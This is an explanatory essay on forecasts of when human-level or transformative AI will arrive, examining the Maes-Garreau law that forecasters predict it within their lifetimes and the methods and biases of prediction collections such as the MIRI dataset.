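# Predictions of when transformative AI will arrive: do forecasters place it within their own lifetimes, and what do collections of predictions show?

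## What is the claim that people predict AI within their own lifetimes, and where did it come from?

Predictions of when machines will match human minds are nearly as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, forecast that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1993 the mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Smith quotes both predictions on a Times of Israel blog. In May 2024, a Google product head asked Elon Musk how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence, and Musk replied "Next year". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) revisited his answer shortly before that deadline.

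All of these are timeline predictions, which are statements from which a reader can derive a date for the arrival of some level of AI. They need not name a year. For example, "within thirty years", written in 1993, gives 2023.

Several people have collected predictions of when transformative AI will arrive and tried to learn something from them about the forecasters. Their best-known conclusion is that forecasters expect it within their own lifetimes, often near the end. The technology writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. If he is right, a predicted date for AI may depend more on when the forecaster was born than on anything about computers.

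### What the dates are dates for

Forecasters have predicted dates for different events. Most collections record dates for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly what a human mind can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is another name for this, though definitions differ in detail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

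Surveys also ask about the full automation of labour, which requires that employers actually put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. A forty-year-old who accepted both medians in 2023 would expect to see HLMI at sixty-four but not to live to see full automation. Even when the definition stays the same, the way a survey frames its question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

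Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition depends on AI's effects, a forecaster who expects slow adoption can predict human-level AI long before transformative AI.

The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast to foresee. The term comes from Vinge in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Next Big Thing?*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to attach a date to it, around 2045. Fourmilab, a website that reviews his argument, lists three of his dates: about 2020 for $1,000 of hardware with the computing capacity of a brain, about 2030 for machine intelligence that passes for human in conversation, and about 2045 for the Singularity. A collection of predictions could correctly list Kurzweil under either 2030 or 2045, and that fifteen-year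 difference affects whether his forecast falls within his expected lifespan.

Mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, is another separate event. The claim about lifetimes began with uploading, and people later applied it to AI.

### From a talk in Linz to a law

In June 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. The festival's programme, Ars Electronica's *The 8th Day* (1993), lists her on a morning panel about "The Desire for Immortality". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had supervised Maes as a postdoc, was in the audience and later described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Brooks writes that Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted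 that people would download their consciousness into silicon. She plotted their predicted dates along with the years in which they would turn seventy, and the years "matched up for each of them", so the technology would arrive just in time for them.

This is nearly all the evidence. According to *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007), Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Her text in the festival's catalogue, *Building Artificial Creatures* (Maes, 1993), is about something else, a system in which people interact with animated animals by gesture. Brooks's account omits the number of predictors, their names, and how close to seventy a date had to fall to count as a match. He also published it years after the event. *Review of Flesh and Machines* (Kurzweil, 2002), which discusses his book, appeared in *Wired* in February 2002, almost nine years after Linz.

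Brooks and Kelly also describe slightly different exercises. In Brooks's version, Maes searched for anyone who had publicly predicted uploading. Kelly describes a group of Maes's colleagues, all men, and the dates he mentions are for the Singularity. He explains that these colleagues thought the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to invent uploading, so a person who survived until the Singularity would never have to die. On that reasoning, the two dates nearly coincide. For anyone who does not share it, a pattern in uploading predictions is not evidence about the Singularity, let alone about human-level AI.

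Larry Yaeger, who worked at Apple and was one of Maes's fellow panellists, is an awkward case for the theory. In the motto he supplied for the panel in the programme, he said he had fallen for artificial life because, just before he died, he would like to copy his entire consciousness onto a computer and live on in the chips. Yet he thought he would probably not live to see this happen, according to *Frankensteins' New Successors* by the panel's moderator, Madzia (1993). Nobody can now check whether Yaeger appeared on Maes's plot.

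The law's second name comes from Joel Garreau, a journalist whose book *Radical Evolution* sets out three scenarios for where genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology might take human beings. Thompson's *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* lists them as Heaven, Hell and Prevail. Kelly credits Garreau with noticing the same hope that Maes had noticed, and with extending it beyond uploading. On this view, once a technology begins to look achievable, people tend to expect it in the near future, within their own lifetimes.

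Kelly turned these two hunches into a definition and a law. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and set it one year before that person's expected death. He stated the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

Kelly's law covers any date up to the forecaster's death, so a prediction for next year satisfies it as well as one for the last year of the forecaster's life. Maes's observation was much narrower, because the predicted dates all fell when the forecasters would be about the same age. Kelly's law also applies only to favourable predictions. Vinge's 1993 forecast was not obviously favourable, since it said the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. Many forecasts of human-level AI are similarly mixed, and anyone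 testing the law has to decide how to treat them.

### Kelly's own collection

Since the original data were gone, Kelly, with a researcher's help, gathered all the predictions of the Singularity he could find and charted them against the predictors' birth dates. He reports that in about half of the cases, particularly those from the previous fifty years, the predictors expected the Singularity within their own lifetimes, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

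It is hard to call this a law, because half is not "most". Kelly also reached a half only by assuming a very generous lifespan of 100 years. That gives a forecaster aged forty-five another fifty-five years, while Maes's standard of seventy gives him twenty-five. Had Kelly used seventy, the share would have stayed the same or fallen.

The collection also has no baseline to compare the half with. Suppose every forecaster said "twenty years from now". Those under fifty would then have placed the event before their seventieth birthday, even though their age had no influence on what they said. To show that lifetimes matter, Kelly would need to show that more dates fall within them than would if forecasters ignored their age. He also gathered whatever predictions he could find, and people who expect a Singularity soon may well talk about it most.

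*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by the research group AI Impacts, similarly describes Kelly's search as small and as support for only a "very weakened" version of the law, namely that many people predict AI within their lifetime. Kelly acknowledged that he had not looked into many predictions about other technologies to confirm the general law.

### Horizon and lifetime gap

The horizon of a prediction is the number of years from when it was made to the predicted date. The lifetime gap is the predicted year minus the year the predictor can expect to die. A negative gap means that the predicted date falls within the predictor's expected lifetime.

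Suppose a forecaster who is 45 in 2005 predicts human-level AI in 2045. The horizon is 2045 − 2005, or 40 years, and calculating it requires no assumptions. Calculating the lifetime gap requires the forecaster's year of birth, 1960, and an assumption about how long such people live. The assumptions used in this small literature give three different answers.

| Assumed lifespan | Who used it | Expected year of death | Lifetime gap |
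|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Maes, in her plot | 2030 | +15 |
| 80 | Kelly, for the baby boomers | 2040 | +5 |
| 100 | Kelly, in his count | 2060 | −15 |

So the same prediction breaks the law if we assume a lifespan of 70 or 80 years, but obeys it if we assume 100. None of the three figures is right, because life expectancy depends on the age a person has already reached. If the lifespan is fixed at 70, for example, no prediction by a 72-year-old can fall within his lifetime. An actuarial table avoids this problem by giving the expected remaining years at each age.

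A difference of a few years changes the conclusion of Kelly's best-known illustration. He writes that the baby boomers were born around 1950 and have an expected lifespan of about eighty years, so most of them should be dead by 2040, which is also the average date people give for the Singularity. But 1950 plus eighty is 2030, so on Kelly's own figures the average predicted date comes ten years after the typical boomer's death instead of coinciding with it.

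### Three claims under one name

People who cite the Maes-Garreau law may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that forecasters predict AI within their own lifetimes, meaning that most lifetime gaps are negative. Checking this requires the date of each prediction, the date predicted, the predictor's year of birth and a reasonable estimate of life expectancy. It also requires a comparison of the kind Kelly's count lacks, because short horizons produce negative gaps by themselves. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories now expect AGI within one to four years. Nearly any adult who expects this is predicting AGI within his own lifetime, so the prediction is not evidence about his attitude to death.

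A much stronger claim, which Maes seems to have illustrated, is that forecasters predict AI shortly before they die. If so, the gaps should cluster just below zero whatever the forecaster's age, and older forecasters should give shorter horizons, by roughly a year for each year of age. A thirty-year-old colleague of the forecaster in the example should predict something like 2060, not 2045. Testing this requires forecasters of widely different ages, because among men born within a few years of one another, a shared guess about the date would look the same as a shared concern with mortality. The claim looks unlikely to hold for human-level AI, since AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between age and horizon in the MIRI dataset, a collection of AI predictions published in 2012.

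The final claim is that forecasters choose these dates because they want to escape death. Maes's own interpretation was of this kind. Kelly quotes her suggestion that women might feel less desire for immortality in silicon because pregnancy and birth give them a more concrete way to copy themselves. Forecasters' birth dates and predicted dates cannot establish a motive, however well they line up. We would need to know what each forecaster hoped for, preferably from a record made before the forecast, because someone who concludes on technical grounds that uploading is near may begin to hope for it afterwards.

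Another test is to compare predictions of different events. AI Impacts points out that uploading and the Singularity might save a person from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI by itself would not. If the wish to avoid death influences predictions, the pattern should be strong for uploading and weak for human-level AI. Maes could then have been right about the predictions she plotted even if the law fails for AI. AI Impacts also proposes checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society expect it sooner.

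Some people want to live forever but still reject an early date for AI. Yaeger was one. The undated web page *I'm a strong believer in actually building things* describes technological immortality as inevitable, but calls the AI promoters' estimates absurd and suggests two hundred years instead. These cases cannot refute a claim about a general tendency, but they show that people can want to live forever without predicting that they will.

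Kelly offered a different explanation that does not involve a fear of death, and he presented it as a difficulty for his own law. He argued that the pace of change has made it very hard to imagine what life will be like after we die. Forecasters predict what they can imagine, so their forecasts fall within their own lifetimes. Kelly said that everybody carries around a "personal mini-singularity", which happens when they die.

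This explanation and the wish to escape death both predict dates within the forecaster's lifetime, so a count like Kelly's cannot show which is right. Forecasts of unwelcome events could, because someone who expects AI to end the human era has no reason to want it before he dies, but has as much trouble as anyone else picturing the century after his death. If pessimists place their dates within their own lifetimes as often as optimists do, a failure of imagination is the better explanation.

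## How have collections of AI predictions been assembled?

Maes kept no data and Kelly's collection was small, so researchers who wanted to test the Maes-Garreau law on human-level AI used the MIRI dataset. Its makers collected the predictions they could find, and later editors removed about a third of them. These choices affect what the dataset can show about forecasters.

### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

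In *AI timeline prediction data*, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford credits the Singularity Institute and Luke Muehlhauser with commissioning and paying for the dataset. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched for predictions, Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute sorted them into categories, and Armstrong assigned the dates.

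Wang and Potter found 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, write that Wang and Potter searched the literature systematically, but do not give the search terms, the archives and languages covered, or the rule for stopping, so another team could not repeat the search to check the result.

Only 95 of these were timeline predictions. Armstrong and Sotala count anything that constrains our expectations of the future as a prediction, and many such statements about AI give no date. Some writers describe a scenario, such as mass unemployment if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Others propose a plan, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, or point to an obstacle. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, argued in 2012 that nobody could build an AI without a fundamentally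 new understanding of epistemology.

Anyone who accepts Deutsch's argument has less reason to expect AI early, but the argument doesn't include a year. Armstrong and Sotala had to leave out undated predictions to compare dates, so the remaining 95 predictions cannot represent people who think AI is impossible, or people who think it is possible but refuse to guess when.

They also labelled each of the 95 predictions as expert or non-expert, which gave 62 expert predictions and 33 others. Experts had a background in a relevant field, which could be software development rather than AI research. Journalists, other writers and amateurs counted as non-experts. The non-experts include Armstrong himself, who predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207 and disowned that date when he released the data.

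Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, which often took some interpretation. He released the spreadsheet in two versions, one with his dates and one without, and encouraged others to settle on their rules in advance and assign their own dates.

### The cut to 65

AI Impacts edited the list before producing its own dates. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the revised total as 65 "at last count". AI Impacts also added some predictions missing from the original, so it must have deleted more than thirty.

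Some of the deleted entries were results of large surveys that the original list counted as single predictions. A survey median has no single forecaster whose birth year could be used to calculate a lifetime gap, and it is unclear how much weight it should have beside a remark by one journalist. Other deleted entries were duplicates from different sources. Writers tend to repeat famous predictions, so keeping the duplicates would probably have given well-known forecasters extra weight.

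AI Impacts also removed repeat predictions that the same person made within less than ten years. Without some such rule, a futurist who gives the same date in every interview could fill much of the list. But the rule also hides changes of mind, and its effect can depend on which prediction an editor keeps first. The mathematician I. J. Good is a useful example, because Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces his views over eleven years:

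| Year | Good's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1959 | a really useful artificial brain in about 20 years |
| 1962 | an explosive development in machine intelligence in 1978 |
| 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by the end of the century |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

An editor can keep both Good's 1959 and 1970 estimates, but keeping the one from 1962 or 1965 means dropping all the others. The collection can therefore include one or two predictions from Good, and his horizon could be as short as sixteen years or as long as thirty-five.

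AI Impacts removed some entries because they did not seem to be about general AI, and others because it thought they had been collected in a biased way and saw no way to correct the bias. The second reason is hard to apply consistently. Muehlhauser thinks the 65 remaining predictions may also be a heavily biased sample, so applying the same standard to them might mean deleting most of them.

Under Armstrong's own method of assigning years, the revision left the median at 2030 and raised the mean from 2040 to 2046, though AI Impacts warns that a few extreme outliers have a large influence on the means. The median therefore depends little on the entries AI Impacts removed, but it could still depend on the original search, which supplied most of the entries in both versions.

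### Who made the predictions

Muehlhauser helped commission the dataset and later became one of its critics. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, he sorted the 65 predictions by who made them.

| Group | Predictions | Share of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 | 8% |
| Futurists from linked 1990s circles | 18 | 28% |
| People interviewed by Alexander Kruel, 2011–2012 | 23 | 35% |
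| Other | 19 | 29% |

Muehlhauser's text gives 29 for the last group, but this must be a slip, because the four groups would then add up to 75 instead of 65. He also says that the three named groups make up about 70% of the collection. Their 46 predictions are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so the correct figure is 19. He may have written the percentage instead of the count, since 19 is 29% of 65.

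The dataset has very few individual predictions from some periods. Muehlhauser notes only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. His reading of the field's history suggests that few experts were discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, so the gap may partly reflect a real lack of predictions. But 67 British and American computer scientists gave their views on the question in a 1972 survey, so people in the field evidently had opinions about dates, even if few published them.

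The people in the largest group were asked for their predictions. Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist (someone who hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits), emailed questions to researchers. His message, reproduced on the page *interview series on risks from ai* on the community blog LessWrong, had the subject line "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence". He addressed the recipient as a noted expert, named those who had already taken part, and explained that the interview was for LessWrong. He asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress.

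According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 people, and the 20 who fully answered this question gave a median of 2035 for the 50% chance. These are survey answers, yet they make up about a third of a dataset that people usually treat as a collection of public statements. They also have their own selection problem, because anyone who thought AI risk was a silly subject, or who didn't want to appear on the blog, could ignore the email.

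Kruel's choice of interviewees also affects how predictions in the dataset seem to differ between professions. AI Impacts compared predictions made since 2000 by 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers, and found that the AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier. AI Impacts also counts 27 Kruel interviewees in the dataset, and classes 10 of them as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. So as many as 23 of the 29 people in the comparison may have been Kruel's interviewees. The exact number is uncertain, partly because Muehlhauser counted only 23 interviewees in all, perhaps from a later version of the list. Either way, the dataset provides little evidence about AI researchers whom Kruel did not interview.

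The eighteen futurists were closely linked, because they all discussed transhumanism and the Singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or were in regular contact with people who did. We should not treat their forecasts as eighteen independent opinions, since they had heard many of the same arguments. But including them makes the Maes-Garreau law more likely to show up in the dataset, because many transhumanists hope that technology will save them from death. If the pattern is still missing, that is stronger evidence against the law than its absence from a random sample of computer scientists would be.

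Muehlhauser thinks the searchers' social network helps to explain this mix of people. Wang and Potter were working for MIRI, which had created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been an active member of Extropy Chat. Most of the 65 predictions were therefore easy for Wang and Potter to find. Muehlhauser suggests that people with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

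He did not do that second search, so we do not know how different its results would be. But while reading histories of AI, he found several qualifying forecasts that were missing from the dataset, and he expected further reading to uncover many more. He also notes that much of the dataset was compiled without access to the original sources, and that later accounts of AI predictions often differ from the originals.

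### What goes into a large total

Some later collections are much bigger, mainly because they count different things. AI Impacts (2015) expanded the MIRI list into a database of 1,300 public predictions, including survey results. Of these, 888 came from a single informal online poll and 412 from all other sources. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also gives a figure of around 1,300, but as the number of predictions that existed as of 2018, although AI Impacts collected the data in 2015.

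The technology research company AIMultiple has a still larger total. In November 2026, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* advertised an analysis of 10,000 predictions, up from 9,800 in February. The page lists its main sources: 11 surveys with more than 6,000 participants, 3,900 predictions from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus, and the views of 18 individual researchers. These add up to roughly 10,000, and the individual researchers make up about 0.2% of that.

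It is hard to say what is being counted in such a total. A survey respondent answers someone else's question. A trader on a prediction market may buy because the price looks too low, without holding a firm view about the date. The same person can also be counted more than once, by answering two surveys or forecasting on two sites. And the questions concern different events, including the arrival of AI that can do 90% of economically relevant tasks, AI that can do 99% of paid tasks, and AI that can pass a demanding Turing test.

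Dilmegani's chart averages surveys, markets and individuals separately, which is a more careful presentation than the headline's, but readers may remember the total. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* described an earlier version, with about 8,600 predictions, as an analysis of thousands of expert opinions. If that version had a similar mix of sources, many of those opinions came from anonymous users of forecasting sites.

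Another list, the wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines*, puts survey medians in the same table as dates from individuals such as Elon Musk. AI Impacts had removed survey results from the MIRI dataset to avoid mixing the two. The wiki's editors don't state a rule for finding predictions, although their notes propose additions, including "some famous people's views like Bill Gates".

### Starting from people, or from failures

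Other collectors start with people they already know of. In 2024 a researcher at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, started a list of individual predictions by taking well-known names and checking whether each person had recently given a date. Many had not. The results leaned heavily in one direction. The researcher attributed this to being new to the AI safety community and having heard first of the people most worried about AI. To balance the list, the researcher looked for sceptics of short timelines and added the economist Robin Hanson.

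This correction gave readers a better idea of the range of opinion, but not of how common each opinion was, because the share of sceptics now depended on how many the researcher chose to add. A reader of the list also pointed out that sceptics give numbers less often, so there are fewer sceptical predictions to find.

jessicata, who compiles a yearly collection on LessWrong, openly calls it a convenience sample. The stated preference is for specific predictions, especially about the near term, because these can be checked sooner. That is sensible for anyone who wants to score forecasts, but it makes the collection a poor guide to horizons. Of the 74 predictions made in 2025 about later years, 54 appear under dates up to 2030. Many of the 74 concern other events, such as the size of data centres or the sale of domestic robots. jessicata also acknowledges that people who make notable near-term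 predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

Several lists published in 2026 select predictions by how they turned out. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes one prediction per person. Each is a falsifiable claim about AI or automation by a named notable person, with a deadline that had passed by 28 August 2026. A companion list from Keenable has no such limit per person and contains 44 missed predictions by 30 people. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of 37 forecasts made between 1958 and 2026, includes both failed forecasts and some that are still open.

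A list of failures cannot be used to estimate how often forecasters fail, since the compilers leave out the successes. It would also be a misleading test of the Maes-Garreau law. If two forty-year-olds had made predictions in 2000, one for 2020 and the other for 2070, only the first could be on Keenable's list by 2026, with a date well within the forecaster's expected lifetime. The second forecaster, who did not expect to live to see AI, could not appear for another 44 years. Including only predictions whose deadlines have passed therefore produces short horizons and negative lifetime gaps, whatever forecasters in general believe.

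### Why none of these is a sample

A sampling frame is a list of the members of the population that a researcher wants to study. With this list, the researcher can choose people at random, calculate each person's chance of selection, and count those who do not reply. Surveys of AI researchers can have a sampling frame. For instance, the 738 respondents to a 2022 survey had published at one of two machine learning conferences, and anyone can look up who published there.

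No complete list of timeline predictions exists. People make them in papers, talks, interviews, mailing lists and social media posts, so a collector cannot know how many predictions a search has missed, or whether the missing ones give later dates. An ordinary margin of error would not account for the missing predictions, because it assumes random selection. A larger collection would not solve the problem either if the extra predictions came from the same places.

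A list of forecasters to sample from would be easier to build than a list of predictions. Luu's *futurist predictions*, a study of how well long-range forecasts of all kinds had turned out, used something close to this approach. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and so avoided picking people whose record was already familiar. The list still favours famous forecasters, who may have become famous because their predictions were bold.

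A collector could list everyone who published at a major AI conference in a given year, search for each person's public predictions about human-level AI, and record who had made none. This would reveal what share of the researchers had never publicly given a date, which none of these collections can show.

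## How does a statement become a date, and what goes wrong?

To calculate a horizon or a lifetime gap, a collector has to reduce each prediction to a single year. In *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012), a blog post about the MIRI dataset, Armstrong admits that very few of the dataset's 95 dated predictions gave a year with a 50% chance of human-level AI. Some gave a range of years, some reported a survey, and some concerned a different event, such as the arrival of childlike or superintelligent machines. AI Impacts later assigned years by a different method, and for some statements the two methods give years that are decades apart.

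### Armstrong's rules

Armstrong wanted the year in which each person expected human-level AI, and he called this year a median estimate. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala list his rules:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the entry reported the opinions of several experts, he took the prediction of the median expert.
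- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he took that date and did not adjust it.

Armstrong adds that he never chose a year other than one the predictor had named or the midpoint of a range.

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, or between 1973 and 1978. Armstrong's midpoint rule gives 1975. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), the catalogue on the Boys Who Cried AI website, lists it under 1978. That date is right for a list of failed predictions, because nobody could have called Minsky wrong until eight years had passed, but it is probably a little late as a record of what he expected in 1970.

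The rule for partial and superintelligent AI is harder to defend. Armstrong left these dates unchanged because the list had about as many predictions of subhuman AI as of superhuman AI, and few of either. He presumably hoped that the errors would cancel out. They might in an average, if the gap between partial and human-level AI is about as long as the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, but they cannot for an individual forecaster. If a forecaster expects superintelligence ten years after human-level AI and mentions only superintelligence, the recorded date is ten years too late, which may be enough to put it after his expected death.

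The collector also has to decide what event the predictor had in mind. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala warn that one has to read his paper carefully to find out what would count as one. Their paper describes Alan Turing's 1950 prediction in one place as a 30% pass rate on the Turing test by 2000, and in another as an AI passing the test by 2000. The second wording suggests a more impressive achievement than fooling judges three times in ten.

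### Ranges, deadlines and vague answers

Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" were harder for Armstrong to turn into dates. A collector can read such a phrase as a range starting on the day the person spoke and use the midpoint, or read it as a deadline and use the end. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case.

Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, shows how much the date can depend on the decision. Its forecast of superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" becomes 2023 if read as a deadline, or 2008 if read as a range and recorded at its midpoint. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which gives a midpoint of 2017. Fifteen years later he contributed to *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*,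 and repeated only the later limit. Elsewhere in that report, the journalist John Horgan gives Vinge's view as "no later than 2030". A collector could therefore enter the 1993 prediction under 2008, 2017, 2023 or 2030, with a horizon of fifteen to thirty-seven years.

The predictions of Rodney Brooks, who described Maes's talk in Linz, are just as hard to turn into a date. In the 2008 report he strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligences would not arrive before 2030. He also said that building a machine with four abilities any AGI would need, including the language of a four-year-old and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, might take 10 years or 100. That gives a range of 2018 to 2108, with a midpoint of 2063. Nine years later the same magazine asked ten people when we would have computers as capable as the brain, and Brooks estimated 50 to 100 years, according to Futurism's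 *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017). That gives a range of 2067 to 2117, with a midpoint of 2092. Brooks may hardly have changed his mind, since most of the second range lies inside the first, but someone who saw only the midpoints would conclude that he had pushed his date back by 29 years.

Some of the other answers in 2017 were even harder to convert into a year. Schmidhuber said "soon", which no rule can turn into a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said "within a small number of decades". In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Robin Hanson predicted human-level AI within a century or so if people manage to build brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, and in two to four centuries if they don't. A collector would need to know how likely Hanson thought emulations were to assign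 him a year, and he didn't give a probability.

Armstrong assigned all the years in the MIRI dataset himself, so we do not know how often a second person applying the same rules to the same statements would have chosen a different year.

### Recording limits instead of a best guess

AI Impacts tried to stay closer to what people had said. It recorded one or both of two years for each statement. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist.

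Suppose the forecaster from the earlier example, who was 45 in 2005, had made one of four statements that year. The two methods would treat each statement as follows.

| Statement made in 2005 | Armstrong's rules | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will arrive within a hundred years | 2055 as a range, 2105 as a deadline | 2105 | none |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | no rule | none | 2080 |
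| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | 2502 as a range, 3000 as a deadline | 3000 | none |

Both methods give the same date for "in about a hundred years". For "within a hundred years", Armstrong uses the midpoint, which is fifty years earlier. AI Impacts thinks people who use these two phrases probably don't mean such different dates, and its own method gives both a minPY of 2105. But that method has an obvious weakness when someone says "before 3000". The speaker may well expect AI this century and have chosen a distant date only for emphasis, but the method still records 3000.

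It helps to think of each statement as limiting a year that we cannot observe. Let M be the year in which the forecaster's own probability for AI reaches 50%. Then

maxIY ≤ M ≤ minPY

whenever a statement provides both limits. "In about 2045" fixes M at 2045. "Within a hundred years" tells us only that M is no later than 2105, and "not by 2080" only that M is no earlier than 2080. So a minPY is an upper limit on M, and we should not treat it as an estimate of M. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who thinks AI will probably exist by 2020. If someone asks whether there will be AI in 2060, this person says yes, and the answer enters the data as 2060.

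Limits are sometimes enough to test the Maes-Garreau law. With a lifespan of 80, the forecaster in the table can expect to die in 2040. If he says "not by 2080", his lifetime gap is at least forty years, even though he never says when he expects AI. If he says "within a hundred years", we can't tell whether he expects to see it, because M could fall on either side of 2040.

Armstrong's midpoint would still give him a gap of +15. Worse, if a thirty-year-old had said the same thing in 2005, the midpoint of 2055 would have been the year she turned eighty. She would appear to fit Maes's pattern exactly, but only because of the collector's arithmetic.

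### How far the summary moves

AI Impacts reports the median and mean under each method for both the original list of 95 predictions and its own revised list of 65.

| Method and list | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's dates, original list | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's dates, revised list | 2030 | 2046 |
| minPY, revised list | 2037 | 2067 |
| maxIY, revised list | 2033 | 2067 |

Only the last three rows use the same list, so comparing them shows the effect of the method. The median moves by three or seven years and the mean by 21.

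The outliers that AI Impacts warned about make the means almost useless. Seven of the original 95 dates were later than 2100, including Armstrong's own prediction of 2207, which he later disowned. Replacing that date with 2030 would lower the mean of the original list by 177 ÷ 95, or nearly two years, without changing the median. The original mean is ten years later than the median, so this one prediction accounts for almost a fifth of the difference.

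The mean also depends heavily on how the collector reads distant dates. In a list of 65 predictions, recording one "before 3000" as 3000 instead of 2502 raises the mean by nearly eight years. Three such changes could produce the whole 21-year shift in the table, even if the other 62 predictions stayed the same.

A mean must also leave out people who say "never", whereas a median can include them by ranking them after everyone who gave a date. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 82% of those polled expected human-level AI in more than fifty years or never, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. We can't calculate a mean from this, but the median answer is later than 2056.

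The medians of minPY and maxIY describe partly different people. Someone who says "before 3000" appears only in the minPY column, and someone who says "not by 2080" appears only in the maxIY column. We therefore can't conclude that a typical forecaster in the dataset thought AI would become likely between 2033 and 2037. A better summary would use all the limits together. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and so have only a minimum survival time for them. Their methods could be adapted to forecasts, though 65 predictions from such a mixed group would not give a precise result.

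### When someone says AI will not arrive

A reverse prediction states that AI will not have arrived by a given date, as in "not by 2080." Armstrong's rules do not mention reverse predictions, and the original dataset left some of them out. The clearest case is a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

In 2002 Kapor predicted that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person through a text conversation. Kurzweil bet against him. The bet is for $20,000, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. The stake and the attribution of the prediction to Kapor come from *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the rules come from *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Three judges each spend two hours chatting with the computer and two hours with each of three human volunteers.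 The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat those of at least two volunteers. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins.

The two men disagreed about the same event and the same date, but according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the original MIRI dataset counted the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil and not by Kapor, even though Kapor had made the formal prediction. The later system would give each man an entry, with a minPY of 2029 for Kurzweil and a maxIY of 2029 for Kapor. Barnett (2020), in *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test?*, asked forecasters on the site Metaculus about the outcome, and they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. They may be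 right, but that doesn't affect whether Kapor's opinion belongs in a record of what people expected in 2002.

The original dataset also contained several estimates of exactly 70 years. AI Impacts traces them to a group who were apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors had recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two answers.

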